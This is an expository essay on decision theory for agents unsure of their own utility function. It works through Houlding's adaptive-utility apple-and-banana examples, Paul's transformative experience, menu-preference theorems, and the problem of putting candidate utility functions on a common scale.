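# Decision theory for agents uncertain about their own utility function

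## What does it mean to be unsure of one's own utility function?

Decision theory studies how the choices of an agent, usually a person, should fit with its beliefs and desires. Decision theorists describe the desires with a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. The standard advice is to choose the act with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. In textbook problems, nearly all the uncertainty is about the world outside the agent, such as whether it will rain or whether an egg is rotten. But people are often unsure what they want, too. Someone who has never eaten a banana or had a child may not know what number to assign to doing so, and therefore can't calculate the average.

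Theorists model uncertainty about one's own utility function in two main ways. Some treat the function as one more unknown and assign probabilities to the functions it might be. Others drop the assumption that a single function describes the agent. They use either a set of functions without probabilities or a threshold below which the agent does not respond to differences in value. The choice between these approaches depends a good deal on what "being unsure of one's utility function" means, because the phrase covers several conditions that call for different treatment.

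### Gambles and the numbers that represent them

An outcome is whatever the agent may end up with: a holiday, a piece of fruit, a sum of money. A gamble is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. If a gamble L yields outcome x₁ with probability p₁, outcome x₂ with probability p₂, and so on, then its expected utility is

EU(L) = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ).

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to get the numbers u(x) from an agent's preferences between gambles. They needed four conditions, given here roughly as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015). Completeness means that, of any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. Continuity means that if B ranks between A and C, some gamble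 that yields either A or C is exactly as good as B. Independence means that mixing the same third gamble, in the same proportion, into both A and B does not reverse the agent's preference between them. Preferences over gambles on a finite set of outcomes meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent prefers one gamble to another exactly when its expected utility is higher.

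A holiday example from the same encyclopedia shows how utility is measured. Someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. On a scale where Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok's utility is the chance of Cardiff at which a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam is exactly as good as Bangkok for certain. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok's utility is 3/4.

The choice of 0 for Amsterdam and 1 for Cardiff was arbitrary. If we assign them 1 and 5 instead, the same procedure gives Bangkok 4, which is still three quarters of the way up. Each new number is four times the old one plus one. Bangkok still has a higher expected utility than an even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam, by 0.75 to 0.5 on the old numbers and 4 to 3 on the new ones. The ranking of every other pair of gambles also stays the same, because the change turns each expected utility EU into 4·EU + 1. Multiplying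 a utility function by a positive number and adding a constant is called rescaling, and it never changes the preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern also proved the converse, that any two utility functions representing the same preferences over gambles differ only by a rescaling. Elliott, in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, compares this to measuring the same temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Rescaling keeps Bangkok three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff, but it can change the ratio of Bangkok's utility to Amsterdam's, so it makes no sense to say that Bangkok is four times as good as Amsterdam.

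Changing the utilities of outcomes can change which gamble has the higher expected utility, even if the outcomes stay in the same order. Suppose one gamble gives an even chance of outcomes with utilities 2 and 4, and another gives an even chance of outcomes with utilities 0 and 5. The first has the higher expected utility, 3 against 2.5. If the 5 is raised to 10, the four outcomes stay in the same order, but the second gamble now has the higher expected utility, 5 against 3.

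For most real choices, nobody supplies the probabilities, so the agent has to use its credences (its degrees of confidence). Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that preferences that meet a longer list of conditions determine a unique set of credences and a utility function that is unique up to rescaling.

### The apple and the banana

*Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility* (Houlding, 2008), a doctoral thesis in statistics, gives an example that we will use throughout. A woman is buying fruit at lunch, and the shop has apples and bananas. She has eaten plenty of apples but never a banana. She can look at the banana, smell it and ask her friends about it, but she cannot taste it before she pays.

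Suppose she thinks either of two utility functions may be her own. On u_A the apple gets 1 and the banana 0, and on u_B the apple gets 0 and the banana 1. Houlding calls the unknown variable that picks out the right one her state of mind, and writes it θ. With only two outcomes, the particular numbers matter very little within each candidate, since any function that puts the apple above the banana is a rescaling of u_A. Houlding's own figures, in a later version of the example, match u_A but add 1 to both numbers in u_B, giving the apple 1 and the banana 2. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result concerns one set of preferences at a time, so it does not settle whether a unit on u_A measures as much as a unit on u_B.

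Houlding makes two assumptions about θ that other writers do not always share. The first is that the buyer cannot choose θ, so whether she truly prefers apples does not depend on what she thinks or wishes. The second is that θ does not change when she eats the banana. She finds out what she preferred all along, rather than acquiring a taste for bananas by eating her first one.

### Three conditions that look alike

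Most obviously, the buyer does not know how a banana will taste to her. The philosopher L. A. Paul made this kind of ignorance famous in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, mostly with the example of becoming a parent. A survey of the same name by Villiger (2024) reconstructs the argument. Paul thinks that to value an outcome, a person must imagine what living through it would be like, which nobody can do for a kind of experience they have never had. Without that value, they cannot calculate expected utility. Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, gives a smaller example, in which a coin toss either wins him toast with Vegemite, which he has never eaten, or loses him £1. He knows how he values the status quo and the loss of £1, but he cannot assign a utility to the toast.

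One common reply, which Villiger also reports, is that this is a large amount of ordinary uncertainty. The reply is persuasive for at least some versions of the fruit case. Suppose the buyer knows she prefers something soft and sweet to an apple, and an apple to something bland and mealy. Then she knows her utility function over tastes. She doesn't know how bananas taste to her, and "banana" has no settled utility only because it is a coarse description of the outcome. Pettigrew's own proposal generalises this move by treating "my utility function is u_A" as one more way the world might be, alongside "the coin lands heads".

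Houlding's subject is the buyer who might know every attribute of a good and still not know whether she prefers it. He distinguishes this case from the one in Erdem and Keane's research on American shoppers choosing laundry detergent, where the shoppers are unsure of a brand's utility only because they are unsure of its qualities. His everyday evidence does not always separate the two cases. He asks why anyone would test-drive a car if they already knew their preference for it, but a test drive also teaches the driver how the car handles.

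A purer case of not knowing one's preferences involves only familiar options. A buyer who has eaten both fruits for years might have a definite utility function and be wrong about it, saying she prefers apples when she doesn't. Isaacs and Levinstein, in *Decision Theory without Luminosity*, think such mistakes are common. Their examples are people who believe they want to lose weight more than they want a snack, and are surprised to find themselves eating yet another cookie, and people who believe they want above all to be faithful to their spouses and then have an affair. They also observe that nobody can feel the difference between two credences that differ only in the ninth decimal place, and they take utilities to raise a similar problem. Buchak points out in *Decision Theory* that von Neumann and Morgenstern's method helps here, because an agent's preferences between pairs of gambles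 determine her utility function even if she cannot discover it by introspection.

There may also be no definite utility function to find. Suppose the buyer knows how both fruits taste and is as self-aware as anyone could be, but still has no settled view of how the apple's crispness weighs against the banana's sweetness. She prefers neither fruit, but she is not indifferent either; a few pence off the banana might well leave her just as undecided. This is called a preference gap, and it violates completeness. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a weightier example, in which it is questionable whether an agent should be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. According to the encyclopedia, many philosophers deny that rationality requires a judgement in such a case. Following Richard Jeffrey, most decision theorists do require that the gaps can be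 filled without violating the other conditions. A buyer can typically fill her gaps in more than one way, and each way that meets all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions yields its own utility function.

These conditions differ most clearly in what would end them. Someone who doesn't know how a banana tastes can find out by eating one. Someone mistaken about her own settled preferences has to watch what she chooses, or question herself more carefully. Someone with a preference gap has nothing to discover and can only make up her mind. In practice the conditions overlap, as when a person wonders whether to have a child. She may be unable to imagine it, may be deceiving herself about how much she wants it, and may have no settled view of how much a career matters compared with a family.

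### What utilities are

Whether someone can be wrong about her own utilities depends on what utilities are, and philosophers disagree about that. Realists hold that utilities measure desires, which exist independently of preferences and help to explain them. Constructivists hold that preferences come first and the utility function summarizes them. Buchak warns that "realism" can also mean the view that utility is psychologically real, which a constructivist can accept. Functionalists, for example, think that utility is psychologically real but that its role in preference is part of what makes it utility, so on Buchak's terms they count as constructivists.

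Pettigrew's case for taking utilities seriously as mental states starts from how people justify their preferences. They mention how much they want certain things and how likely they think those things are. A constructivist cannot accept that as a justification, because on the constructivist account the utilities hold in virtue of the preference they were supposed to support. Constructivists can answer that they at least know what their numbers mean. Bangkok's utility of 3/4 means that the agent is indifferent between Bangkok and a particular gamble, whereas it is much less clear what fact about a desire, apart from any preference, would make its strength 0.75 and not 0.74.

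For a realist, being wrong about one's utilities means being wrong about how strong one's desires are. The dieter may have mistakenly believed that her wish to lose weight was stronger than her desire for the cookie. Or she may have judged her desires correctly and failed to act on them. Realists treat choices only as evidence of desires, so the fact that she ate the cookie is not enough to show which explanation is right.

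A constructivist has to say that the dieter is mistaken about her preferences. If preferences are dispositions to choose, she mispredicted her own behaviour. Isaacs and Levinstein mention another possibility, taken from Daniel Hausman, that a preference is a person's total comparative evaluation of the options, which she may not know. So constructivism allows for error about preferences, but not about a quantity behind them. It also gives rise to an objection to rules that require agents to act on utilities they do not know, since their choices would then seem to reveal different utilities. Preferences can have gaps only if preferring is something more like judging. If it is just choosing, preferences are automatically complete, because the buyer will leave with one fruit, the other, or neither.

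The buyer who has never tasted a banana is harder for constructivists to explain than the dieter. If she would pick the apple if she had to choose now, she already has a preference, and a constructivist can already assign her a utility function that reflects it, including her doubts about bananas. It is then unclear what she is still unsure of. Houlding distinguishes the preferences she acts on while in doubt, which have their own utility function, from the true preferences that θ stands for. A realist can say that desires she already has determine those true preferences. A constructivist probably has to say that u_A and u_B are candidates for the function that would represent her if she knew how bananas tasted to her. She can reasonably be uncertain about that function, but it describes what she would prefer, which her present choices need not reveal.

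These distinctions affect which kind of model fits. A precise model gives every option a single number. A model that puts probabilities on u_A and u_B is precise, because averaging the two functions gives one number for each fruit. An imprecise model describes the agent by a set of utility functions, such as u_A and u_B together, with no probabilities over them. Probabilities clearly make sense for a buyer who is ignorant of something she could find out. They are harder to interpret for a buyer with a preference gap, because a probability of 0.6 on u_A would have to be the probability that u_A is her utility function, and by hypothesis neither function is. The ignorant buyer can be 60 per cent confident that u_A is her utility function, but she still needs some basis for that figure.

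## Can the agent put probabilities on its possible utility functions?

Before she tastes a banana, the fruit buyer already has some evidence about whether she would like it, such as its smell and her friends' opinions. In the 1970s the economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed treating such evidence as a statistician would treat evidence about any unknown quantity. In *Adaptive Utility*, Cyert and DeGroot (1987) complain that the usual theory lets people revise their probabilities when they learn something but gives them no way to revise their utilities. In their own theory, the agent gives each candidate utility function a probability and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. She multiplies each candidate's probability by how likely the new evidence would be if that candidate were hers, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

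Houlding took up the idea three decades later and worked on its foundations. If u(r|θ) is the utility of outcome r when θ is the agent's state of mind, her mean utility for r is

u(r) = Σ P(θ)·u(r|θ),

where the sum runs over all the states of mind she thinks possible. Houlding calls this average her adaptive utility, because it changes as her beliefs about θ change.

Suppose the buyer is 90 per cent confident that u_A is her utility function, so that P(u_A) = 0.9 and P(u_B) = 0.1. The apple's mean utility is 0.9·1 + 0.1·0 = 0.9 and the banana's is 0.9·0 + 0.1·1 = 0.1, so she should buy the apple. We are assuming for now that a unit on u_A measures as much as a unit on u_B. We are also assuming that she should go by her beliefs about her utility function, even if it is actually u_B.

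### A single lunch

For a single choice, the buyer's doubts about her utility function make no practical difference. Take a gamble that yields outcome x₁ with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂, and so on. She could work out its expected utility on each candidate and then average the results, or she could average the candidates first and use the mean as if it were her known utility function. Both methods give the same number, because the order of the two sums does not matter:

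Σ_θ P(θ)·[Σ_i p_i·u(x_i|θ)] = Σ_i p_i·[Σ_θ P(θ)·u(x_i|θ)] = Σ_i p_i·u(x_i).

So she makes the same purchase as someone who knows for certain that apples are worth 0.9 to her and bananas 0.1, and an observer couldn't tell the two buyers apart. Houlding concludes that adaptive utility has little benefit for one-off decisions.

The two sums can be swapped only if the probabilities p_i are the same for every θ. One of Houlding's own examples shows how they might differ. A customer must choose between a shop that sells only chocolate cake and one that sells either carrot cake or sponge. She may think the second shop's owner is good at guessing what his customers will like. To add numbers to the example, suppose chocolate cake is worth 0.6 to her. She thinks she is equally likely to prefer carrot or sponge, and whichever she prefers is worth 1 and the other 0. Her mean utility function gives carrot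 and sponge 0.5 each, so under it the chocolate shop is the better choice. But if the owner guesses right 80 per cent of the time, the second shop is worth 0.8. The mean utility function gives the wrong choice because it leaves out the connection between what she likes and what she will be offered.

### Several lunches

Suppose that the buyer is only 60 per cent confident of u_A, and that she will buy lunch at the same shop today and tomorrow. In Houlding's figures, which are more convenient here, the apple is worth 1 on both functions, and the banana is worth 0 on u_A and 2 on u_B. She can therefore find out which function is hers by eating a banana, but not by eating another apple. The banana's mean utility today is 0.4·2 = 0.8, which is less than the apple's 1.

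| Plan | Total if u_A is hers | Total if u_B is hers | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple on both days | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Banana today, then whichever she turns out to prefer | 1 | 4 | 2.2 |
| Apple today, banana tomorrow | 1 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Banana on both days | 0 | 4 | 1.6 |

She should eat the banana today. Its expected utility is 0.2 lower than the apple's, but eating it raises the expected utility of tomorrow's lunch from 1 to 1.4, because she will then know which fruit to buy. Statisticians call that gain of 0.4 the value of the information. A buyer who already knew that bananas were worth 0.8 to her would have nothing to learn and would eat apples on both days, so the equivalence holds for a single lunch but not for two. Waiting until tomorrow to try the banana is worse than never trying it, because she would have no later lunch at which to use what she learned.

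Houlding shows that a buyer with n lunches ahead of her should start with the banana if P(u_A) is below n/(n+1), which is 2/3 for two lunches. The buyer who was 90 per cent sure she preferred apples would need at least ten lunches to make the experiment worthwhile. Cyert and DeGroot (1987), in *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility*, describe this kind of exploratory consumption as an investment that yields information.

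Trying a banana is worth less if its taste is poor evidence. Houlding mentions that the buyer may not know whether her first banana was ripe. Suppose that its taste indicates the right function only 70 per cent of the time. If she likes it, Bayes' rule raises her probability for u_B from 0.4 to 0.28/0.46, or about 0.61, and she buys another banana tomorrow. If she dislikes it, the probability drops to about 0.22 and she goes back to apples. Tomorrow's lunch now has an expected utility of only 1.1, and the whole plan 1.9, so she does better to stick with apples.

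The agent doesn't have to observe her exact utility, either. Cyert and DeGroot suggested that she might notice only whether an outcome was better or worse than she had expected. Houlding applies this to an owner who must decide, in each of three periods, whether to keep an unreliable machine or replace it permanently. She loses 1.5 units of utility if she replaces it in the first period, 1 in the second and 0.5 in the third. She doesn't know how much the unreliability will bother her, but expects to lose about 0.51 units from it per period. If she could learn nothing, she would replace the machine at once, since she would expect to lose about 1.53 by keeping it throughout. But she can keep it for one period and then replace it only if the experience was worse than she expected, which reduces her expected loss to 1.42.

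Cyert and DeGroot went further and argued that the prospect of learning should affect the first choice even if the agent will learn the same thing whatever she chooses. Houlding thinks they were mistaken. If a friend is going to tell the buyer tomorrow which fruit she prefers, she has no reason to eat a banana today to find out. This objection holds for separate lunches, but not for choices that restrict later ones. Suppose the shop offers a discount worth 0.1 to anyone who orders two days' apples in advance. If the buyer will learn nothing before tomorrow's lunch, she should take the offer, since 2.1 is more than 2. If her friend will tell her tomorrow whatever she does, she should turn it down, because ordering in advance would stop her from using what she learns. She can instead eat one apple today and expect 1 + 1.4 = 2.4.

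### Keeping options open

To detect uncertainty about tastes from choices alone, economists have used the same reason for turning down the discount. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considers an agent who chooses a set of options now and picks one of them later. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, give the example of someone who chooses a menu months before ordering dinner from it. If she knew what she would want that evening, a menu would be as good as its best dish, so a menu of fish and steak could not be better than both a menu of fish alone and a menu of steak alone. If she strictly prefers the menu with both dishes to each of the others, she must be allowing for more than one possible taste.

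Kreps proved that, under weak conditions, an agent who never minds having extra options chooses menus as if she had a list of possible future tastes. She values a menu x at

V(x) = Σ_s max U(b,s),

where s runs over the possible tastes, and the maximum is the utility of whichever dish b on the menu is best for taste s. The theorem does not assume that she has any such list in mind. It derives the list from her choices, which should appeal to constructivists about utility.

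Very different lists of possible tastes can fit the same choices. Dekel and colleagues describe an agent choosing among menus drawn from three dishes, who always prefers the longer menu and is indifferent between menus of the same length. She may have three possible tastes, each with a different favourite dish worth 2 and the other two worth 1. If we add up the value of the best dish on the menu under each taste, menus of one, two and three dishes are worth 4, 5 and 6. Or each taste may value the dishes at 2, 1 and 0, with each dish taking each place once. The totals are then 3, 5 and 6, which rank the menus the same way.

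They solved this by putting lotteries on the menu. Suppose a menu has two options, dish 1 and an even chance of dish 2 or dish 3, and we add a third, an even chance of dish 1 or dish 2. With the first list of tastes, the menu is worth 5 with or without the addition. With the second list, the addition raises the menu's value from 4.5 to 5, because the new lottery is the best option under one of the tastes. Dekel and colleagues proved that choices between such menus determine an essentially unique set of future preferences, as long as each of those preferences satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. They also allowed for agents who sometimes want a shorter menu, for instance to avoid temptation. In a later corrigendum with Todd Sarver, they strengthened the conditions for two of their three kinds of representation, after finding examples in which the original conditions were not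 enough.

Even with lotteries, choices between menus do not reveal how probable each taste is, because they depend only on each taste's probability multiplied by its utilities. The buyer who gives u_A a probability of 0.6 and u_B 0.4, with a utility gap of 1 between the fruits under each, chooses menus exactly like someone who gives each a probability of 0.5 but has a gap of 1.2 under u_A and 0.8 under u_B. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, points out that the standard models cannot separate tastes from beliefs, and avoids this problem by letting the choice of menu depend on observable circumstances. Ahn and Sarver add data on what the agent later picks from the menu. When she correctly anticipates those choices, the two kinds of data together determine the probabilities and the sizes of the utilities.

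Ahn and Sarver's method suits someone whose tastes vary from one evening to the next, but it is harder to apply to Houlding's buyer, whose θ never changes. Once she has tried a banana, she will choose bananas every time or never, so the frequency of her later choices can't be used to infer how confident she was beforehand. Wanting a longer menu is also limited evidence that she is unsure of her tastes. She may want both soup and salad available because she can't predict the weather, even if she is certain which she prefers on a cold day.

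### Evidence from detergent

The most influential study of learning by trial in real purchases is Erdem and Keane's *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (1996), which used Nielsen scanner data on laundry detergent. According to Houlding, the data recorded the purchases of 3,000 households in two American test markets. In the paper's models, shoppers get noisy evidence about a brand's quality from using the detergent and seeing advertisements, and update their expectations by Bayes' rule. A shopper's estimate after several purchases is a weighted average of the starting estimate and the evidence so far, and the starting estimate counts for less as evidence accumulates.

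Erdem and Keane compared two versions. In one, shoppers buy whatever has the highest expected utility now. In the other, they also consider how today's purchase will help them choose later, like the woman who eats a banana today for the sake of tomorrow's lunch. The forward-looking version fitted the data better by the usual statistical tests, but both gave similar estimates and similar predictions about marketing. Both also assumed Bayesian learning, which fitted the data very well compared with common rules of thumb such as exponential smoothing, where recent purchases count for more than older ones. The study is therefore better evidence that shoppers learn from experience than that they buy unfamiliar brands to learn about them.

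The estimates also showed that shoppers were averse to risk in a brand's quality, which put them off unfamiliar detergents. Ching, Erdem and Keane (2013), in *Learning Models*, explain that this works against the value of experimenting. If utility were linear in quality, a new brand could charge slightly more than an equally promising old one, because buying it also brings information. With enough risk aversion, shoppers will instead pay more for the brand they know, even if they expect it to be slightly worse. Apparent brand loyalty may therefore be caution about the alternatives. Ching and colleagues add that it is difficult to separate learning from other influences on whether people repeat or change their purchases, such as habit or how much detergent they have left.

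In these models, shoppers are unsure only about how well a detergent cleans. But a household that learns a brand cleans well may well make the same purchases as one that already knew this and learns how much it cares about clean clothes, so scanner data alone usually can't distinguish them.

### Caution about the untried

Uncertainty about preferences may call for its own kind of caution. Houlding and Coolen (2011), in *Adaptive utility and trial aversion*, define trial aversion as an aversion to decisions whose resulting utility is highly uncertain. Houlding's thesis gives the example of a buyer choosing between an apple and a banana. She is equally likely to be in state of mind 1, where she prefers apples, 2, where she is indifferent, or 3, where she prefers bananas. The apple is always worth 1. If the banana is worth 0, 1 or 2 in the three states, its mean utility is also 1. If it is worth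 0.31, 1 or 1.41, its mean utility is about 0.9, so she should choose the apple, even though her average state of mind is still 2. Houlding calls her trial averse because the banana's mean utility is lower than its utility at her average state of mind.

The definition of trial aversion depends heavily on how the states are numbered. If we relabel them 0.31, 1 and 1.41, the average label is 0.90, the utility at that label is 0.90, and the same buyer making the same choice no longer counts as trial averse. The measure is informative about her only when θ has a meaningful scale of its own. The mean utility function also cannot represent a dislike of uncertain utility as such, because it gives a banana equally likely to be worth 0 or 2 the same value as an apple known to be worth 1.

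Houlding's results on the value of information do not depend on the labels. Suppose one of two sealed bags contains an apple and the other a banana, and the buyer can pick one. If she knows which fruit she prefers, and it is worth 1 to her and the other 0, then finding out which bag is which is worth 0.5. If she thinks she is equally likely to prefer either, finding out is worth nothing, because she still wouldn't know which bag to take. Becoming surer of one's preferences does not always make such information more valuable. In Houlding's counterexample, the buyer becomes more and more confident that she is indifferent between the fruits, so knowing which bag is which matters less and less.

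### Assigning probabilities before the experience

All of this requires the agent to assign probabilities to her candidate utility functions. That is easy enough when the choice involves a banana, but L. A. Paul's argument about transformative experience suggests that it may not be when she is deciding whether to have a child.

Pettigrew's reply is to write the agent's utilities into the states of the world. Take his Vegemite bet, with the toast on heads and the £1 loss on tails. Give the status quo a utility of 0 and losing £1 a utility of −1. Suppose, for illustration, that the toast is worth 4 if he likes Vegemite and −2 if he doesn't. There are three states to consider: heads and he likes it, heads and he doesn't, and tails. If he is 70 per cent confident that he will like it, their probabilities are 0.35, 0.15 and 0.5, and the bet is worth

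0.35·4 + 0.15·(−2) + 0.5·(−1) = 0.6.

He should take the toast. At 40 per cent confidence it is worth −0.3, and he should refuse. To decide, he needs to know how good or bad the toast might be for him and how likely each possibility is. Other people's reactions to Vegemite are evidence about both, and he does not need to imagine the taste.

Paul does not think this is good enough for a choice like parenthood. If the woman relies on surveys and what other parents tell her instead of her own first-person sense of what her life would be like, Paul regards her choice as inauthentic. The surveys may also be a poor guide, since the average parent might be quite unlike her, but that calls for less confident probabilities rather than for none. The objection about authenticity concerns what makes a choice her own, so even if Paul is right, it does not follow that the expected utility is undefined.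 Patients also routinely rely on other people's experience of side effects they have never had themselves, without seeming to give up responsibility for their decisions.

A more serious difficulty is that becoming a parent may change what she wants, whereas Houlding's θ stays fixed. If having a child gives her new preferences, her utility function as a mother is not a candidate for the one she has now. She can still assign probabilities to her possible future utility functions and average them. But the average measures how well things can be expected to go by her later standards, and she may reasonably ask why those should override her present ones. Pettigrew's device gives her a way to represent her uncertainty, but it does not answer that question.

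Paul suggests that people facing such choices should ask whether they want to discover what the new life, and their new preferences, would be like. This resembles the value of information in the banana example, but the buyer's first banana is worth trying because it improves later lunches. A woman who will have at most one child, and who will never use what she learns in another decision, gets no value of that sort. Discovery can be a reason for her to become a parent only if she wants it for its own sake, and then it belongs in her utility function with everything else she wants.

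### Is it always about how an outcome will feel?

The examples of bananas, Vegemite and parenthood might suggest that people are unsure of their utilities only because they don't know how things will feel. If so, an agent could in principle replace its candidate utility functions with one known utility function over experiences.

Houlding only partly succeeds in describing a different kind of uncertainty. In one of his examples, a patient choosing between treatments may care only about recovering quickly, or may give equal weight to milder side effects. She could know exactly how long each recovery will take and how severe the side effects will be, and still not know which utility function is hers. But she has never needed such treatment before, so someone who thinks the uncertainty is always about feelings can say that she doesn't know what the side effects or the extra weeks of illness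 will feel like.

The dieter who eats another cookie is a harder case, because she knows what cookies taste like. Even she may be wrong about how being thinner will feel. A better test is an outcome that the agent will never experience. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to leave her money to a hospice or an orchestra. She has volunteered at the hospice and attended the orchestra's concerts for years, and she knows what each would do with the money. She will be dead when it is spent, so she will not experience the result, but she may still be unsure which she cares about more.

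She could sign either will tomorrow, find out how she feels about the decision, and still wonder whether she had chosen the cause that mattered more to her. So she is not just unsure how she will feel. Counting "the money goes to the cause she cares about more" as a feature of the outcome doesn't support the original claim, which was that the missing detail is an experience. This detail isn't an experience, and any uncertainty about utilities can be moved into the outcomes this way, because an outcome paired with a state of mind can always serve as a more detailed outcome.

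When the woman could not give time to both causes, she gave up weekends for one of them. That choice is evidence about θ if she has a settled preference. But if she has a preference gap, she cannot learn from her past which utility function is hers.

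## How can different utility functions be put on one scale?

The fruit buyer's calculations assumed that a unit on u_A measures as much as a unit on u_B. Her preferences don't guarantee this, because we can multiply u_B by any positive number without changing the preferences it represents. But doing so changes the mean of u_A and u_B, and a different fruit may then have the highest mean.

Houlding illustrates the problem with two decisions, d₁ and d₂, and two candidates that the agent considers equally likely:

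| | d₁ | d₂ |
|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 2 | 4 |
| u₂ | 1 | 0 |
| Mean of u₁ and u₂ | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3·u₂ | 3 | 0 |
| Mean of u₁ and 3·u₂ | 2.5 | 2 |

She should choose d₂ if we use u₂, and d₁ if we use 3·u₂, although both functions represent a preference for d₁. So the mean utility function is undefined until the candidates share a scale, just as we can't average lengths of 3 and 5 if the first is in metres and the unit of the second is unknown. Boutilier (2003), in *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility*, also objects that decisions based on such an average depend on which version of each utility function we happen to use.

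Only the units cause trouble here. If we add a constant c to u₂, the mean utility of every option rises by P(u₂)·c, and the ranking stays the same. That is why it did not matter that Houlding's numbers for u_B were 1 higher than ours. (The zero points would matter too if her choice could affect which candidate was hers, but Houlding assumes that it can't.)

Suppose, then, that the apple scores 1 higher than the banana on u_A, and the banana scores k higher than the apple on u_B. For a single lunch, she should buy the banana if P(u_B)·k is greater than P(u_A). If she is 90 per cent confident of u_A, she should buy it only if k is more than 9. The value of experimenting also depends on k. With k = 1, she needed at least ten lunches ahead of her to make a first banana worthwhile, but with k = 3 she needs only four.

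### Why her choices don't reveal k

Each candidate affects the mean utility function only through the product P(θ)·u(x|θ). If we multiply a candidate's utilities by some positive number c_θ and divide its probability by the same number, the product stays as it was. The new probabilities may not add up to 1, so we divide them all by their total, C = Σ P(θ)/c_θ. This gives

P′(θ) = P(θ)/(c_θ·C) and u′(x|θ) = c_θ·u(x|θ),

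and therefore

Σ P′(θ)·u′(x|θ) = (1/C)·Σ P(θ)·u(x|θ).

The new mean is a rescaling of the old one, so the same choice always maximizes both. In Houlding's example, d₁ and d₂ had mean utilities of 2.5 and 2 with equal probabilities and 3·u₂. With the original u₂ and its probability raised to 3/4, they have mean utilities of 1.25 and 1, half as much. An agent who is 75 per cent confident of u₂ therefore makes the same choices as one who is 50 per cent confident of it but has three times as much at stake if u₂ is her utility function.

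As we saw, choices between menus have this limitation. Watching her learn does not help either. If two agents' products match before they get the same evidence, they still match afterwards under Bayes' rule, up to a common factor, so both agents will try bananas on the same day and later give them up on the same day.

Decision theorists usually find out someone's probabilities by offering bets. Suppose the buyer would pay as much for a ticket that wins £10 if she turns out to prefer bananas as for one that wins £10 if she turns out to prefer apples. We can infer that she thinks the two equally likely only if we assume that £10 is worth the same to her on u_A and u_B. This is an instance of the problem of state-dependent utility, which Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane analysed in 1990. Houlding mentions a punter who likes the racehorse Red Rum more than Desert Orchid, and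 so gets more out of winning £100 on Red Rum. Someone who knew only that he would pay the same for either bet couldn't tell whether he thinks the horses equally likely to win, or thinks Desert Orchid twice as likely to win and gets twice as much utility from a win on Red Rum. Savage's theorem picks out a unique set of credences only on the assumption that each outcome has the same utility in every state of the world, which his conditions on preference do not establish.

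This convention is usually harmless when the unknown state is which horse wins. But when the unknown state is θ, we can't adopt it for every outcome, because the candidate utility functions are supposed to disagree about how good some outcomes are. We might still adopt it for a few outcomes on which they agree, and most of the proposed remedies do something similar.

### A shared best and worst outcome

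Boutilier's solution, as Houlding reports it, applies when all the candidate utility functions have the same best and worst outcomes. We set the utility of the best outcome to 1 and that of the worst to 0 in every candidate. The agent can then treat her choice as a two-stage gamble, in which the first stage determines which utility function is hers and the second determines which outcome she gets.

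The condition is quite natural when someone knows what she wants but not how cautious she is. In one of Houlding's examples, the agent can receive anything from 0 to 100 units of money, and her candidate utility functions are rescalings of log(r + θ), where r is the amount and θ is 10, 20 or 30. A lower θ means more aversion to risk. All three functions increase with r, so 100 is always best and 0 always worst. On the shared scale, receiving 20 units for sure has a utility of about 0.46, 0.39 or 0.35 respectively. If she thinks the three candidates equally likely, the mean is 0.40, and she should give up the 20 units for any gamble that offers more than a 40 per cent chance of 100 and otherwise nothing.

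Apples and bananas do not meet the condition, since the best fruit on u_A is the worst on u_B. Houlding objects that the condition rules out all such reversals. We could try to meet it by adding outcomes that the buyer is sure about. Suppose going hungry is worst on both candidates and a free restaurant meal is best. Suppose also that, on this scale, the apple beats the banana by 0.1 on u_A and the banana beats the apple by 0.3 on u_B, so k = 3. If she is 70 per cent confident of u_A, she should buy the banana, because 0.3·0.3 = 0.09 is more than 0.7·0.1 = 0.07.

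The top of the scale need not be a restaurant meal, since a holiday would be better still on both candidates. Suppose that the meal is halfway from going hungry to the holiday on u_A, but only a quarter of the way on u_B. With the holiday at 1, the fruit gaps shrink to 0.05 and 0.075, k drops to 1.5, and she should buy the apple, even though nobody has offered her a holiday and her opinion of fruit hasn't changed. Both scales satisfy Boutilier's condition, but they can't both be right about k. The candidates must therefore agree on more than which outcomes are best and worst. The distance between those outcomes must also matter equally to her on every candidate, and the condition gives her no reason to think it does.

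### Gambles on her own tastes

Houlding's own method has her judge that distance directly. She considers pairs of an outcome and a state of mind, and assigns a utility of 1 to the best pair overall and 0 to the worst. For each candidate, she then takes its best outcome and decides what chance of the best pair, with the worst pair otherwise, would be exactly as good. She does the same for its worst outcome. These two probabilities fix that candidate's unit and zero point, so she does not have to go through every outcome in between.

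Take Houlding's patient, who is choosing between treatments. Each treatment gets a score t for speed of recovery and a score s for mildness of side effects, both from 0 to 1. On the first candidate, utility is t. On the second, it is a rescaling of 0.5t + 0.5s. The patient decides that perfect scores with the first state of mind make the best pair, and zero scores with the first state of mind make the worst. Perfect scores with the second state of mind are as good as a 0.7 chance of the best pair, and zero scores with it are as good as a 0.2 chance. The second candidate is therefore 0.5·(0.5t + 0.5s) + 0.2. (The thesis prints 0.4 and 0.3 in place of 0.5 and 0.2, but this is a slip in solving its own equations.)

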